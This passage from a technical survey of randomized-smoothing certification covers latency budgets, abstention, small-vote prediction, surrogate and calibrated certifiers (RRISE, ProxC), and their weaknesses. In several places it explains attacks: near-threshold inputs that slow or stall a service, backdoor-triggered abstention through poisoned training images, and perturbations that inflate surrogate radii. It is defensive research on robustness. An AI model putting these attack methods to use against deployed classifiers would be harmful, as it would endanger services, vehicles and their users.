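An attacker can try to slow the system down by looking for inputs with p_A near the threshold. The smoothing guarantee limits how far a small change can move an input towards the threshold, because changing an input by a distance δ reduces its true radius by at most δ. If the required radius is 0.5, an input with a true radius of 0.6 might need a change of only 0.1 to reach the threshold, but one with a true radius of 1.5 needs a change of at least 1.0. An attacker who can make changes only up to the required radius can bring an input to the threshold only if its true radius is at most twice the required radius.

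This limit doesn't help an online service whose users supply the whole input. An attacker can take one picture that the service certifies easily and another that it rejects, and blend them in different proportions. Because p_A changes gradually as the blend changes, some mixture lies on the threshold. The response time can guide the search, since the service takes longer as the mixture gets closer to the threshold. Neither Voráček nor Horváth and colleagues tested inputs chosen this way, so their averages describe only ordinary test images.

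Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied a related attack that makes a certifier abstain. When a certified system abstains, something else has to take over, such as a slower program or a person. The average cost per input is then

c_model + a·c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. If the network and its certificate take 5 milliseconds and a person takes 5 seconds, the average is 55 milliseconds when the system abstains on 1% of inputs and about 2.5 seconds when it abstains on half. One of their examples is an app store that sends uncertified programs to human reviewers, whom an attacker could overwhelm.

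In one of their attacks, the attacker cannot change the existing training data but adds a few images that carry a small mark and random labels. The same mark on a later image prevents certification. Adding 1% of such images reduced the share of certified predictions on marked images by up to 95 percentage points. The tests do not measure how vulnerable randomized smoothing is, because they used certifiers that calculate fixed bounds instead of sampling. But the cost formula applies to any system that can abstain, and an attacker can use near-threshold inputs without access to the training data.

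### Stopping at the deadline

With a confidence sequence, the system can stop sampling a slow input when the latency budget runs out and use the interval reached so far. The interval's lower limit is a valid bound on p_A, from which the system calculates a radius or abstains, as in CERTIFY.

Suppose p_A is 0.86, which gives a true radius of 1.08σ, and the system needs 1σ. With a typical run of votes, the betting sequence takes about 8,700 passes to certify 1σ. If the deadline comes after 1,000 passes, it can certify about 0.86σ.

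The system can use the full α for every radius it might report, because a certificate for one radius covers every smaller one. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the same kind of ordering to test many safety margins for a controller at once. The interval also stays valid if the system uses the votes so far to decide how much more time to give an input, or resumes the vote later when the processor is free.

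Allowing sampling to stop early slightly reduces the radius that a full-length vote can certify. The table compares the largest certifiable radii after unanimous votes at α = 0.001.

| Noisy passes at the deadline | Clopper–Pearson, n fixed in advance | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.32σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.29σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 3.03σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.65σ |

A system that always uses its whole time budget does better with an ordinary confidence interval, which stays valid when sampling stops because of the time limit rather than the votes. A confidence sequence is worthwhile when the system can use the time it saves on easy inputs, for example to process images from another camera or handle another request.

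Stopping at the deadline solves the latency problem but doesn't stop the attack. A system that requires a radius of 1σ has to treat a certificate for 0.86σ as an abstention, so an attacker who could previously make the system slow can now make it fall back on its alternative. That alternative must therefore be able to handle every input. The system also needs enough processors for every vote to run until the deadline. With 50 milliseconds for noisy passes, one H200 can complete about 4,700 ResNet-50 passes, nearly nine times the 531 that Voráček's network needed on average at radius 0.5. A service that bought only enough capacity for the average would start missing deadlines once an attacker sent enough near-threshold inputs.

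## Predicting from few samples without a certificate

Certification uses most of its noisy passes to measure the radius. A system that needs only a class can often predict it with 100 passes or fewer. It can run PREDICT, which abstains when the vote is close, or take a plain majority vote, which always returns the leading class. It can also return f's output on a single noisy copy. None of these methods produces a radius, and they differ in how reliably they return the smoothed classifier's answer, g(x).

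### What each method guarantees

PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α for every input, even one that an attacker has altered, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise. The actual risk is usually lower, because a wrong class must first lead the vote, and α limits only the chance that its lead is then large enough to pass the test. With 100 votes, α = 0.001 and two classes almost equally likely to receive each vote, PREDICT returns the wrong one about four times in 10,000.

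At α = 0.001, PREDICT also needs at least 11 votes to return a class, so a system with time for only ten passes would always abstain. With exactly 11 votes, all must be for the same class, and with 20 votes split between two classes, at least 18 must be for the same one.

The failure probability of a plain majority vote depends on how far the top class is ahead, which the system doesn't know. If f returns the top class on 90% of noisy copies, a majority of 100 votes is practically never wrong. If f returns it on 51% and one other class on the rest, the same vote picks the other class about 42% of the time.

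A single noisy pass returns the top class with probability p_A. Even at p_A = 0.99, a camera system that classifies ten frames a second would return a different class about once every ten seconds. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) treats such a classifier as a defence in its own right and shows that a developer can bound how much accuracy an attack will cost. For Gaussian noise, a change δ can lower the probability of any class by at most

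2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1.

The bound is 4 percentage points for a change of 0.1σ and 38 points for a change of σ. It requires no vote and no knowledge of p_A, but it applies to an average over many noise draws, and any one draw can still give a wrong answer.

### PREDICT on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The time for 1,000 passes is estimated from the other two.

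| Noisy passes | Time per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 s | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | about 1.5 s | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 15 s | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Almost all the wrong answers are errors of g itself. Cohen and colleagues approximated g(x) by the most common class in 100,000 passes, and the share of images on which PREDICT returned a different class rounds to zero in all three rows.

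Most abstentions at 100 passes were on images that g misclassifies. Between 100 and 10,000 passes, the abstention rate falls by 11 percentage points, while the rate of correct answers rises by four points and the rate of wrong answers by seven. A plain majority of the same 100 votes would return a class for every undecided image, but probably the wrong one for about two-thirds of them.

At the ResNet-50 speeds given earlier, PREDICT with 100 passes fits most real-time latency budgets. The driving scene with 20 objects is harder, because each object gets only about 16 votes and at least 15 of them must agree.

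### How much of g's robustness a small vote keeps

A certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier g, but a live system approximates g with a vote over a finite number of noisy samples. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, point out that g "does not exist in practice" and that the finite vote behaves randomly near g's decision boundary. An input near that boundary can therefore get different classes on successive calls.

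The proof of the certified radius also shows how much of the vote an attack can take away. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the top class keeps at least the share

p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Suppose p_A is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, so the true radius is 1.16. The table shows the worst case for 100 votes, in which all votes not for the top class go to a single other class.

| Size of change | Share left for the top class | One noisy pass is wrong | Majority of 100 is wrong | PREDICT abstains |
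|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 20% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | under 0.01% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 63% | 37% | 0.3–0.6% | 78% |
| 1.10 | 55% | 45% | 13–18% | 99% |

(The ranges for the majority vote depend on whether a 50–50 tie counts as wrong.)

At a distance of 0.5, 100 votes choose the class as reliably as 100,000. At 1.1, g's answer is still certain not to change, but a plain majority fails in roughly one case in six. PREDICT almost never returns the wrong class at that distance, but it nearly always abstains.

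With more votes, PREDICT reliably returns a class at greater distances. For this input, it returns a class at least 99% of the time up to a distance of 0.80 with 100 votes, 1.05 with 1,000 and 1.13 with 10,000. In general, this distance is shorter than the true radius by about 0.73σ with 100 votes, 0.22σ with 1,000 and 0.07σ with 10,000. With 100 votes, PREDICT may therefore abstain more than 1% of the time on an input whose true radius is below 0.73σ, even without an attack.

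An attacker who needs only one success in several attempts can stay inside the certified radius. At a distance of 1.1 in the example, ten attempts against a plain majority produce at least one wrong answer with a probability of 76–86%. Against a single noisy pass, 20 attempts at a distance of only 0.5 do so with a probability of up to 86%, and a moving camera gives the attacker that many attempts in two seconds. Maho and colleagues instead define an adversarial example by its success rate and assume that attackers want a rate above one half. On this definition, the finite vote is slightly harder to defeat than g, because an attacker has to go about 0.1σ beyond g's boundary to succeed 80% of the time against 100 votes.

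### Small votes under attack

Tests of small votes usually show some gain in robustness, though often against attacks that were not designed to defeat the vote. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) used majority votes over 20 noisy copies of each input. The classifiers were language models that judged from a text description of network traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers, whether it was part of an attack. Li added noise only to the 14 to 27 values that a remote attacker can set directly. The vote reduced the attackers' success rate from 16–19% to 8.6% on one data set and from 4–5% to at most 1.6% on another. Li built these attacks against a simpler classifier and reused them on the language models, so an attack designed to defeat the vote might do better.

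*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on networks that forecast where other road users will go. The attacker is another driver who misleads the forecast by slightly changing how they drive. Because a forecast is a path and not a class, the defence averages 20 forecasts made from noisy inputs instead of counting votes. The researchers added noise either to the recorded positions or to the accelerations and other control inputs that produced them.

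The table shows each network's average forecast error in metres, using the setting Schumann and colleagues recommend for it. The attack could move the other car's recorded path by up to one metre.

| Network and traffic | No attack, ordinary | No attack, averaged | Attack, ordinary | Attack, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
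| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Averaging helped under attack in all four cases, though by only 2% in the first. On roundabouts, it nearly triples Trajectron++'s error when there is no attack, although Schumann and colleagues claim in their summary that the method doesn't compromise ordinary accuracy. An unsuitable kind of noise can also make attacks worse. With strong noise on the control inputs, Trajectron++'s error under a weaker attack rose from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. The paper does not state whether the attacks were recalculated against the averaged forecast, so the gains may be smaller against an attacker who knows about the defence.

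Maho and colleagues found that using fewer votes can even make a smoothed classifier look safer. They tested ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs with three attacks that used only the returned class, allowing up to 2,000 queries per photograph. All three attacks needed larger changes to the photographs when there were fewer votes. These changes were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Raising σ reduced accuracy but did little to stop the attacks.

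A small vote disrupts these existing attacks because each one looks for the point where the answer changes by repeatedly halving the distance between an input with the original class and one with a different class. With few votes, answers near the boundary are random, so the search ends in the wrong place. One attack, HSJA, sometimes crashed. An attacker could avoid much of this problem by submitting each input several times and taking the most common answer, so the result doesn't show that a small vote is inherently harder to defeat.

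Research on a related defence, adversarial purification, gives more reason for caution. Purification uses a generative network to remove an attacker's changes before classification, and many versions involve randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how this randomness can hide the information an attacker needs to improve those changes, and reports that later evaluations found the original robustness figures too high.

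*Keep It Real* (2025) measured the effect of repeated attempts on one such defence. The test began with 64 correctly classified images and ran 100 rounds of an attack. The defence classified 28.1% of the images correctly on average over the last 50 rounds. Its estimated worst-case accuracy over the repeated attempts was 14.1%, or nine images. Testing a randomized defence only once on each altered input can substantially overstate its robustness against an attacker who keeps trying.

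### Forced abstention

PREDICT's abstention test prevents most wrong answers, but it also lets an attacker block a correct answer by making the classifier abstain. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) gives an example with a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. The attacker altered a QAM64 signal so that the network would label it QAM16. Of 20 noisy copies, the network labeled 14 correctly and six as QAM16. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 11.5% of the time, which is above even the lenient α of 0.05, so the classifier abstained where a simple majority vote would have returned the correct label.

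This attack reduces availability, a system's ability to answer when needed. Abstention rates without an attack are a poor guide to the risk. Cohen and colleagues measured an abstention rate of 12% on unaltered photographs at 100 passes, but in the example above, an attacker might raise the rate to 99% on an input with p_A = 0.99.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class stays ahead of the others by a set margin. The reliable distances calculated above are such radii. If a vehicle must classify signs despite changes of size 0.8, an input with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 just meets the requirement with 100 votes. But 100 votes on a live input cannot establish that p_A is 0.99, because even a unanimous result supports only p_A ≥ 0.933. A developer can measure p_A in advance for test images, but not for each live input.

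Training the base classifier to handle noise can reduce abstention without adding live passes. On one of Li's data sets, the two language models abstained on 78% and 60% of inputs in a certification test with 200 votes per input. After Li doubled the number of noisy copies of each training example, these rates fell to 12% and 3%. Raising the number of votes from 200 to 1,000 helped much less. It reduced abstention by at most 5.6 percentage points across six combinations of model and data set, because most of the undecided inputs had no clear majority. On another data set, however, the extra training raised one model's abstention rate from 8% to 16%.

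### When no answer comes back

A system that abstains needs a fallback. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that keep the system available but give worse answers from those that preserve the quality of answers at the cost of delay or refusal. For fallbacks that always answer, they calculate the system's average performance as

u = (1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback,

where a is the abstention rate. If the main system is right 95% of the time and a simpler fallback 70%, the average is 94.8% when the system abstains on 1% of inputs. An attacker who forces abstention on 99% reduces it to 70.3%.

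The simplest fallback is to return the leading class anyway. This turns PREDICT back into a plain majority vote, with the same 13–18% failure rate at a distance of 1.1. The system can still report that the vote was close, which helps if another component, such as a map or a second sensor, can check the answer. If time remains, the system can also draw more votes, but it has to allow for repeated testing when it sets α.

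A vehicle has to act even when its classifier abstains on a traffic sign. It can briefly reuse the class from an earlier frame, but an altered sign stays in view and may cause abstention in every frame. It can also slow down or stop, but stopping is safe only if the surrounding traffic can cope with it, and it gives an attacker a way to block a road. It can ask the driver to take over, but a driver needs seconds to respond. In an example from Lorenz and colleagues, a sticker on a sign activates a hidden flaw in the recognition network, and every affected car hands control to its driver. An attacker might achieve the same effect against PREDICT without tampering with the network, by using a sticker that makes the vote nearly even.

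An online service usually has more fallbacks to choose from. A login system can refuse access when it cannot identify a user. This keeps intruders out, but an attacker who can alter legitimate users' images can lock those users out. If a network monitor lets undecided traffic through, attackers can get in more easily because they only have to leave it undecided, not cause a wrong classification. If it raises an alarm for undecided traffic, they can flood staff with alarms. The service should choose the fallback according to which error does more harm, and limit how many undecided requests one user can send.

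*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) proposes ACES, which combines a smoothed classifier with a larger ordinary network. A smoothed selector decides which of the two classifies each input. If the selector's vote is undecided, ACES returns the class both classifiers agree on, or abstains if they disagree. The ordinary network runs only once per input, so it adds little to the total computation.

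On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier alone classified 57.2% of images correctly and certified 42.2% at a radius of 1.0. One setting of ACES classified 80.0% correctly and certified 28.2% at the same radius. At that setting, the selector sent 45% of images to the smoothed classifier with certainty, and most of the others received an answer without a guarantee. ACES gives more correct answers on ordinary images, but if an input is near the selector's boundary, an attacker may be able to make the selector send it to the unprotected network and then attack that network.

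## Learned and calibrated substitutes for sampling

Some methods avoid the large vote by training a surrogate network to predict the vote shares from the original image in one pass, or by calibrating a quick test that approves most of the inputs that full sampling would certify. Both save thousands of noisy passes but weaken the guarantee.

### Predicting the vote shares

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) built surrogates for CIFAR-10. They ran the base classifier f on 100,000 noisy copies of every training image and stored the share of votes for each class. They then trained the surrogates to predict these shares from the image without noise. Collecting the votes took 180 to 190 hours, while training the largest surrogate took 70 minutes.

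Their system certifies an image in three steps:

1. Choose the class by running PREDICT with 100 noisy passes.
2. Run the surrogate once. If its top class differs from PREDICT's, abstain. Otherwise, multiply its probability for that class by 100,000 to obtain a predicted vote count.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound from this count and convert it into a radius.

Computing a radius with the smallest surrogate takes 18 milliseconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for 100,000 noisy passes. At σ = 0.25, the average radius fell only from 0.435 to 0.390, whereas ordinary certification with 100 votes gave 0.206.

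The radius is an estimate, not a certificate, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for votes from independent noisy passes, and the 100,000 votes in step 2 were never sampled. If the surrogate's probability is too high, the bound is too high as well, and the large assumed sample size narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error.

At σ = 0.25, the smallest surrogate predicted a larger radius than real sampling gave on 20.8% of test images, by an average of 0.139. This count excluded images with radii below 0.25. Most of the larger predictions were probably too large. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a larger prediction isn't necessarily wrong, because sampling slightly underestimates the true radius. But the sampled radii of these images averaged 0.53, where a vote of 100,000 samples underestimates the true radius by only about 0.01. They name the lack of a mathematical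 theory as the method's main limitation.

### How RRISE calculates a radius

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, adds a calibration step that corrects for overconfident predictions. Its surrogate starts as a copy of f, and training changes only the final part that turns the network's internal features into class probabilities. The training minimizes the soft-label cross-entropy

−Σ v_k log q_k,

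where v_k is the stored share of votes for class k and q_k is the surrogate's probability for it. "Soft-label" means that the target is a set of shares instead of one correct class. The loss is smallest when the two sets of numbers match.

The stored shares contain random errors because they come from a finite vote, usually 10,000 passes per image. Cross-entropy is linear in the shares, so these errors average out during training. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which leaves a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

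Conformal calibration measures how far the surrogate errs on inputs kept out of its training and corrects later predictions accordingly. RRISE uses it as follows:

1. Set aside M calibration inputs.
2. Run the surrogate once on each input and record its top class and that class's probability, q.
3. Run f on noisy copies of the same input and calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true probability of that class.
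4. Subtract the bound from q. A large difference indicates an overconfident prediction.
5. Sort the M differences from smallest to largest. The offset t is the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, or zero if that difference is negative.
6. For each live input, run the surrogate once and return its top class. If q − t is above ½, also return the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − t).

With 1,000 calibration images and γ = 0.249, t is the 752nd smallest difference. Suppose t is 0.02 and the surrogate assigns "ship" a probability of 0.97. Subtracting t gives a corrected probability of 0.95, and at σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.41.

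The argument for step 5 assumes that the live input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. The live input's difference is then equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 differences, so it exceeds t with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound can also fail, with probability β. Therefore, q − t is a valid lower bound on the top-class probability p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

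### Certified accuracy and the error allowance

Park and colleagues compared RRISE with ordinary certification from 10,000 noisy passes. They report certified accuracy at radius zero, which counts every correctly classified image with a positive radius.

| Data set | 10,000 passes | RRISE |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 34.75% | 33.91% |
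| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 27.98% | 27.43% |

The largest gap is 0.84 percentage points. But both methods used a total error allowance of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001, so as many as one bound in four could be too high.

RRISE's figures also appear not to use the calibrated bound. Its appendix repeats the test with stricter allowances, which require larger offsets, but reports identical accuracy. For CIFAR-100 with an allowance of 0.01, the offset is 0.76. Since q can't exceed 1, the corrected probability can't exceed 0.24, and no image can receive a certificate. The appendix lists a certified accuracy of 33.91% for this case.

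The offsets show more clearly how stricter settings limit the radius. With an offset of t, the largest radius that RRISE can give is σΦ⁻¹(1 − t). The table lists each average offset, followed by the largest radius it permits.

| Data set | Allowance 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, σ = 0.25 | 0.00: over 0.6 | 0.00: over 0.6 | 0.07: 0.37 | 0.28: 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.02: 0.51 | 0.14: 0.27 | 0.22: 0.19 | 0.40: 0.06 |
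| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.10 | 0.16: 0.10 | 0.44: 0.02 | 0.57: none | 0.76: none |
| Tiny ImageNet, σ = 0.10 | 0.10: 0.13 | 0.33: 0.04 | 0.45: 0.01 | 0.66: none |

With an allowance of 0.001 and 1,000 calibration images, the offset would have to roughly equal the largest difference in the set, so a single badly overconfident prediction could remove every certificate.

The allowance also applies to all inputs, not only to those that receive a radius. Park and colleagues state that if the radius is positive, the surrogate's class matches g's with probability at least 1 − β − γ. Their proof shows only that the bound is too high on at most a fraction β + γ of all inputs. If half of the inputs receive a positive radius and the allowance is 0.25, up to half of those radii could be invalid.

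The paper also reports that RRISE has up to 1.91 times the certified accuracy of the earlier surrogate method, and it attributes the earlier method's failure on harder data to the biased loss. Its experiments suggest that the starting weights matter more. With random starting weights, the earlier method scored 17.76% on CIFAR-100. Increasing the votes per training image from 500 to 10,000 barely changed that score, although it should have reduced the bias twentyfold. When the earlier method started from a copy of f, it scored 40.04%, higher than RRISE's score.

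### When the offline work pays for itself

A surrogate saves computation only if the system answers enough live queries to make up for the work done beforehand. If that work costs C network passes and ordinary certification takes F passes per input, the break-even number of queries is

m = C/(F − 1).

For CIFAR-10, collecting 10,000 votes on each of 50,000 training images takes 500 million passes. Each live query then saves 9,999 passes, so RRISE breaks even after about 50,000 queries. The break-even point is about 60,000 queries for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet. It almost exactly equals the number of training images in each case because offline and live votes take the same number of passes per image. Training the surrogate adds little. The published totals seem to count each batch of 512 images as a single image, but correcting this raises the break-even point by at most about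 6%.

Break-even takes more queries when the alternative uses fewer passes per input. A system that would otherwise make only 1,000 passes per input needs about 500,000 queries to make up for the same offline computation. Park and colleagues report a break-even point of about 180,000 to 210,000 queries against adaptive sampling on CIFAR-10, but the average pass counts they quote imply only 69,000 to 85,000.

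The offline work can also be much smaller. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on 500 votes per image scored 70.38%, compared with 70.26% for one trained on 10,000. Using 500 votes reduces the number of passes needed to collect them from 500 million to 25 million.

A camera recording ten frames a second produces 50,000 frames in 83 minutes, so a vehicle would reach the break-even point quickly. But the vehicle could not have made 10,000 passes per frame in real time, so meeting the deadline is a stronger reason to use a surrogate than reducing total computation. The developer also has to collect new votes for each new version of f and each new noise level. Collecting 10,000 votes for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take one H200 about 38 hours at its full ResNet-50 throughput. Park and colleagues did not test RRISE on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

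### RRISE under attack

A live certificate has to work on inputs that an attacker may already have altered. CERTIFY can do this because its bound holds for any input, and an altered image's certified radius also covers the original if the change was smaller than that radius.

RRISE has no such guarantee. Park and colleagues warn that the calibration may fail if the deployment data change. They do not apply this warning to attacks, but the consequences for attacks follow from the assumptions of their proof.

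The proof assumes that live inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, but an altered image does not. Because the surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once on the image without noise, an attacker can search for a small change that makes it assign a high probability to a wrong class. If that probability is 0.97 and the offset is 0.02, the system reports a radius of 0.41 for the wrong class.

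Calibration on clean images does not solve the problem either. Even if RRISE correctly certifies a clean image, the proof shows only that g gives the same answer everywhere within the radius. The live system returns the surrogate's answer, which a much smaller change to the image could still alter. Park and colleagues describe the surrogate as a "deployable certified classifier", but the certificate applies to g, which the live system never runs.

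Choosing the class with PREDICT, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do, would restore the link to g but require about 100 noisy passes. An attacker could still inflate the radius. RRISE's reported tests use unaltered images, so they do not show how easily such attacks would succeed. RRISE's radii are more useful for estimating how stable g is on ordinary data, for example to find types of images on which g is fragile.

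### ProxC and the unseen clean input

The calibration in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) accounts for altered inputs. The method, ProxC, assumes exchangeability only for the clean input, which the live system never receives. The attacker may make any change to that input up to a fixed size r.

ProxC adds noise to the received input once, runs f and approves the answer if f's score for the chosen class is above a threshold λ. Otherwise it rejects the input. It does not calculate a radius. A false approval occurs when ProxC approves an answer that an attacker has changed. The guarantee limits the average rate of false approvals over future inputs to α, which is 5% in most of the experiments.

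The developer sets λ in four steps:

1. Collect M inputs, which need no labels, and use full sampling to check whether each is certified at radius r.
2. Add noise to each input once, run f and record the score.
3. Reduce the allowance from α to α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).
4. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + u)/(M + 1) is at most α_r. Here u is the number of calibration inputs that score above λ although full sampling did not certify them.

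Step 1 identifies the inputs that could lead to false approvals. If a clean input has a valid certificate at radius r, no attacker can change the answer within distance r of it. So only uncertified inputs can cause a false approval, apart from the small chance that the sampling fails.

The attacker may also try to raise the score that ProxC checks, which Step 3 accounts for. Because the score comes from a noisy copy, the probability of approval has the same Gaussian limit as the votes for a class. A change of size r can raise an approval probability from α_r to at most α. The curve for this limit is concave, so the limit also holds for the average over many inputs.

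For r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%, the reduced allowance is 2.7%, so at most 12 uncertified inputs in a calibration set of 500 may score above the threshold. At r = 0.5 the allowance falls to 0.41%, and ProxC needs at least 244 calibration inputs before it can approve anything. At r = 0.75 it needs about 1,200. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, and standard ProxC approved nothing at r = 0.75.

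Calibrating ProxC on 500 inputs with 2,000 passes each takes a million passes, far fewer than the 500 million RRISE needs for CIFAR-10. Used alone, ProxC saves that many passes after about 510 live inputs. A developer can also recalibrate it on a few hundred recent inputs when conditions change.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC on CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack designed to defeat randomized smoothing. Its average false-approval rate was at most 1.91% at every radius where calibration succeeded.

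### ProxC on ImageNet

The main ImageNet test used ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and a required radius of 0.14. ProxC can work alone or with a fallback that runs full sampling on every input ProxC rejects.

| Method | Certified or approved | Passes to choose the class | Passes to certify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 70.06% | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 50 | 1 | 51 |
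| ProxC with fallback | 72.35% | 50 | 779 on average | 829 |

The "single forward" pass that Zargarbashi and colleagues advertise covers only the decision to approve or reject. The system first chooses a class by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. ProxC therefore needs 39 times less computation overall, although the reduction is 1,950 times for the certification step alone.

The fallback approves 72.35% of images, while full sampling certifies 70.06%. The difference is the 2.29% of images that ProxC mistakenly approved and full sampling would not have certified. The average of 829 passes seems slightly too low because it is based on ProxC rejecting 39.9% of images. Its approval rate of 56.11% implies that it rejects 43.89%, which gives an average of about 907 passes.

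With the fallback, individual inputs differ greatly from the average. An approved image takes 51 passes, and a rejected one takes 2,001. On the Jetson AGX Orin at full ResNet-50 throughput, that is about 8 and 311 milliseconds, so the rejected images, around 40% of the total, would miss a 100-millisecond deadline. An attacker may also be able to force full sampling more often by making ProxC reject more images. This approach therefore saves computation for a service but does little to reduce its tail latency.

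At larger radii, ProxC approves a smaller share of the images that full sampling certifies.

| Required radius | Full sampling | ProxC alone | Fallback, overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 3.8 times |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.4 times |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.9 times |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 1.3 times |

Comparing ProxC only with 2,000 passes overstates its advantage, because a radius of 0.14 is just 0.28σ and small samples can certify it too. If CERTIFY uses 50 passes to guess the class and 50 to calculate the bound, with α = 0.001, it certifies this radius when at least 42 of the second 50 votes agree with the guess. The shares certified by full sampling at larger radii suggest that 55–60% of the images would pass, about as many as ProxC approves. On the AGX Orin, the 100 passes would take about 16 milliseconds instead of 8, and each certificate would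 apply to the individual image.

Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude from their tests that smoothing cannot work with an acceptably small sample. That may be true at larger radii or for networks so slow that even 100 passes take too long. For such slow networks, a variant called ProxC-A needs only one pass, because it takes both the class and the approval from the same noisy output. Its guarantee compares that output with f's answer on the clean input and no longer concerns g. ProxC-A approved 39.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.12, compared with 44.9% for ProxC.

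Another variant, ProxC-H, runs up to 20,000 extra passes on each calibration input to obtain a less conservative threshold. Live inputs still need 51 passes. At radius 0.5, with a vision transformer and a denoiser, ProxC-H raised the share of approved images from 37.5% to 49.8%. It also made approvals possible at radius 0.75.

### Rare but dangerous inputs

CERTIFY gives a pointwise certificate, which is a guarantee for one specific input, up to the failure probability of the sampling. RRISE and ProxC give marginal certificates, which hold on average over future inputs. The difference matters most for rare, dangerous inputs.

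Suppose one frame in a thousand from a vehicle's camera shows a person lying on the road. ProxC with α = 5% could falsely approve an attacked answer on all of these frames and still meet its guarantee, because the frames add only 0.1 percentage points to its average false-approval rate. CERTIFY with α = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of issuing an invalid certificate on each frame. In general, if a class makes up a share π of all inputs, a marginal guarantee of α allows a false-approval rate of up to α/π within that class, or 100% if α is larger than π.

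Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how much the error rate varies by class on CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common. At radius 0.12, about 12% of the approved cat and deer images had no certificate from full sampling, compared with 3.8% of the approved ships. Each of these is only a possible failure, since an attacker may not find a change that works.

A false-approval rate that is low across all inputs can still be high among the approved ones. In an experiment with news articles, the attacker could insert up to five tokens, which are words or parts of words. ProxC approved 4.5% of the articles, and its measured false-approval rate was 3.3% of all articles. This was below the 5% limit, but nearly three-quarters of the approved articles had no full certificate.

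ProxC's average covers clean inputs as they ordinarily arrive, but an attacker can also choose which inputs to attack. If an attack works on 5% of clean inputs, an attacker who can recognize them can target only those and succeed every time. Zargarbashi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker does not control the distribution of clean inputs. That assumption is hard to defend for an online service whose users supply the whole input.

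The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can be too lenient. On CIFAR-10 at radius zero, the false-approval rate averaged 5.02% over many random sets of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 2.29 percentage points. With 1,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.74 points.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each class, but this requires many examples of rare classes. At radius 0.25 and σ = 0.5, each class needs at least 62 calibration inputs before ProxC can approve anything. If a class appears once in a thousand frames, collecting 62 examples takes about 62,000 frames. With α = 0.001 at radius 0.14, the minimum is roughly 2,700 examples, or 2.7 million frames for such a class.

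Separate thresholds also raise a problem that the paper does not discuss. The live system has to choose a threshold based on the class it predicts for the altered input. If an attacker alters a stop sign so that the system classifies it as a speed-limit sign, the system applies the speed-limit threshold. To protect stop signs, it would have to use the strictest threshold for every class, which would reject many more ordinary inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC for tasks that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large data sets, monitoring robustness or deciding which requests need full sampling.

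## Certificates calculated from one pass

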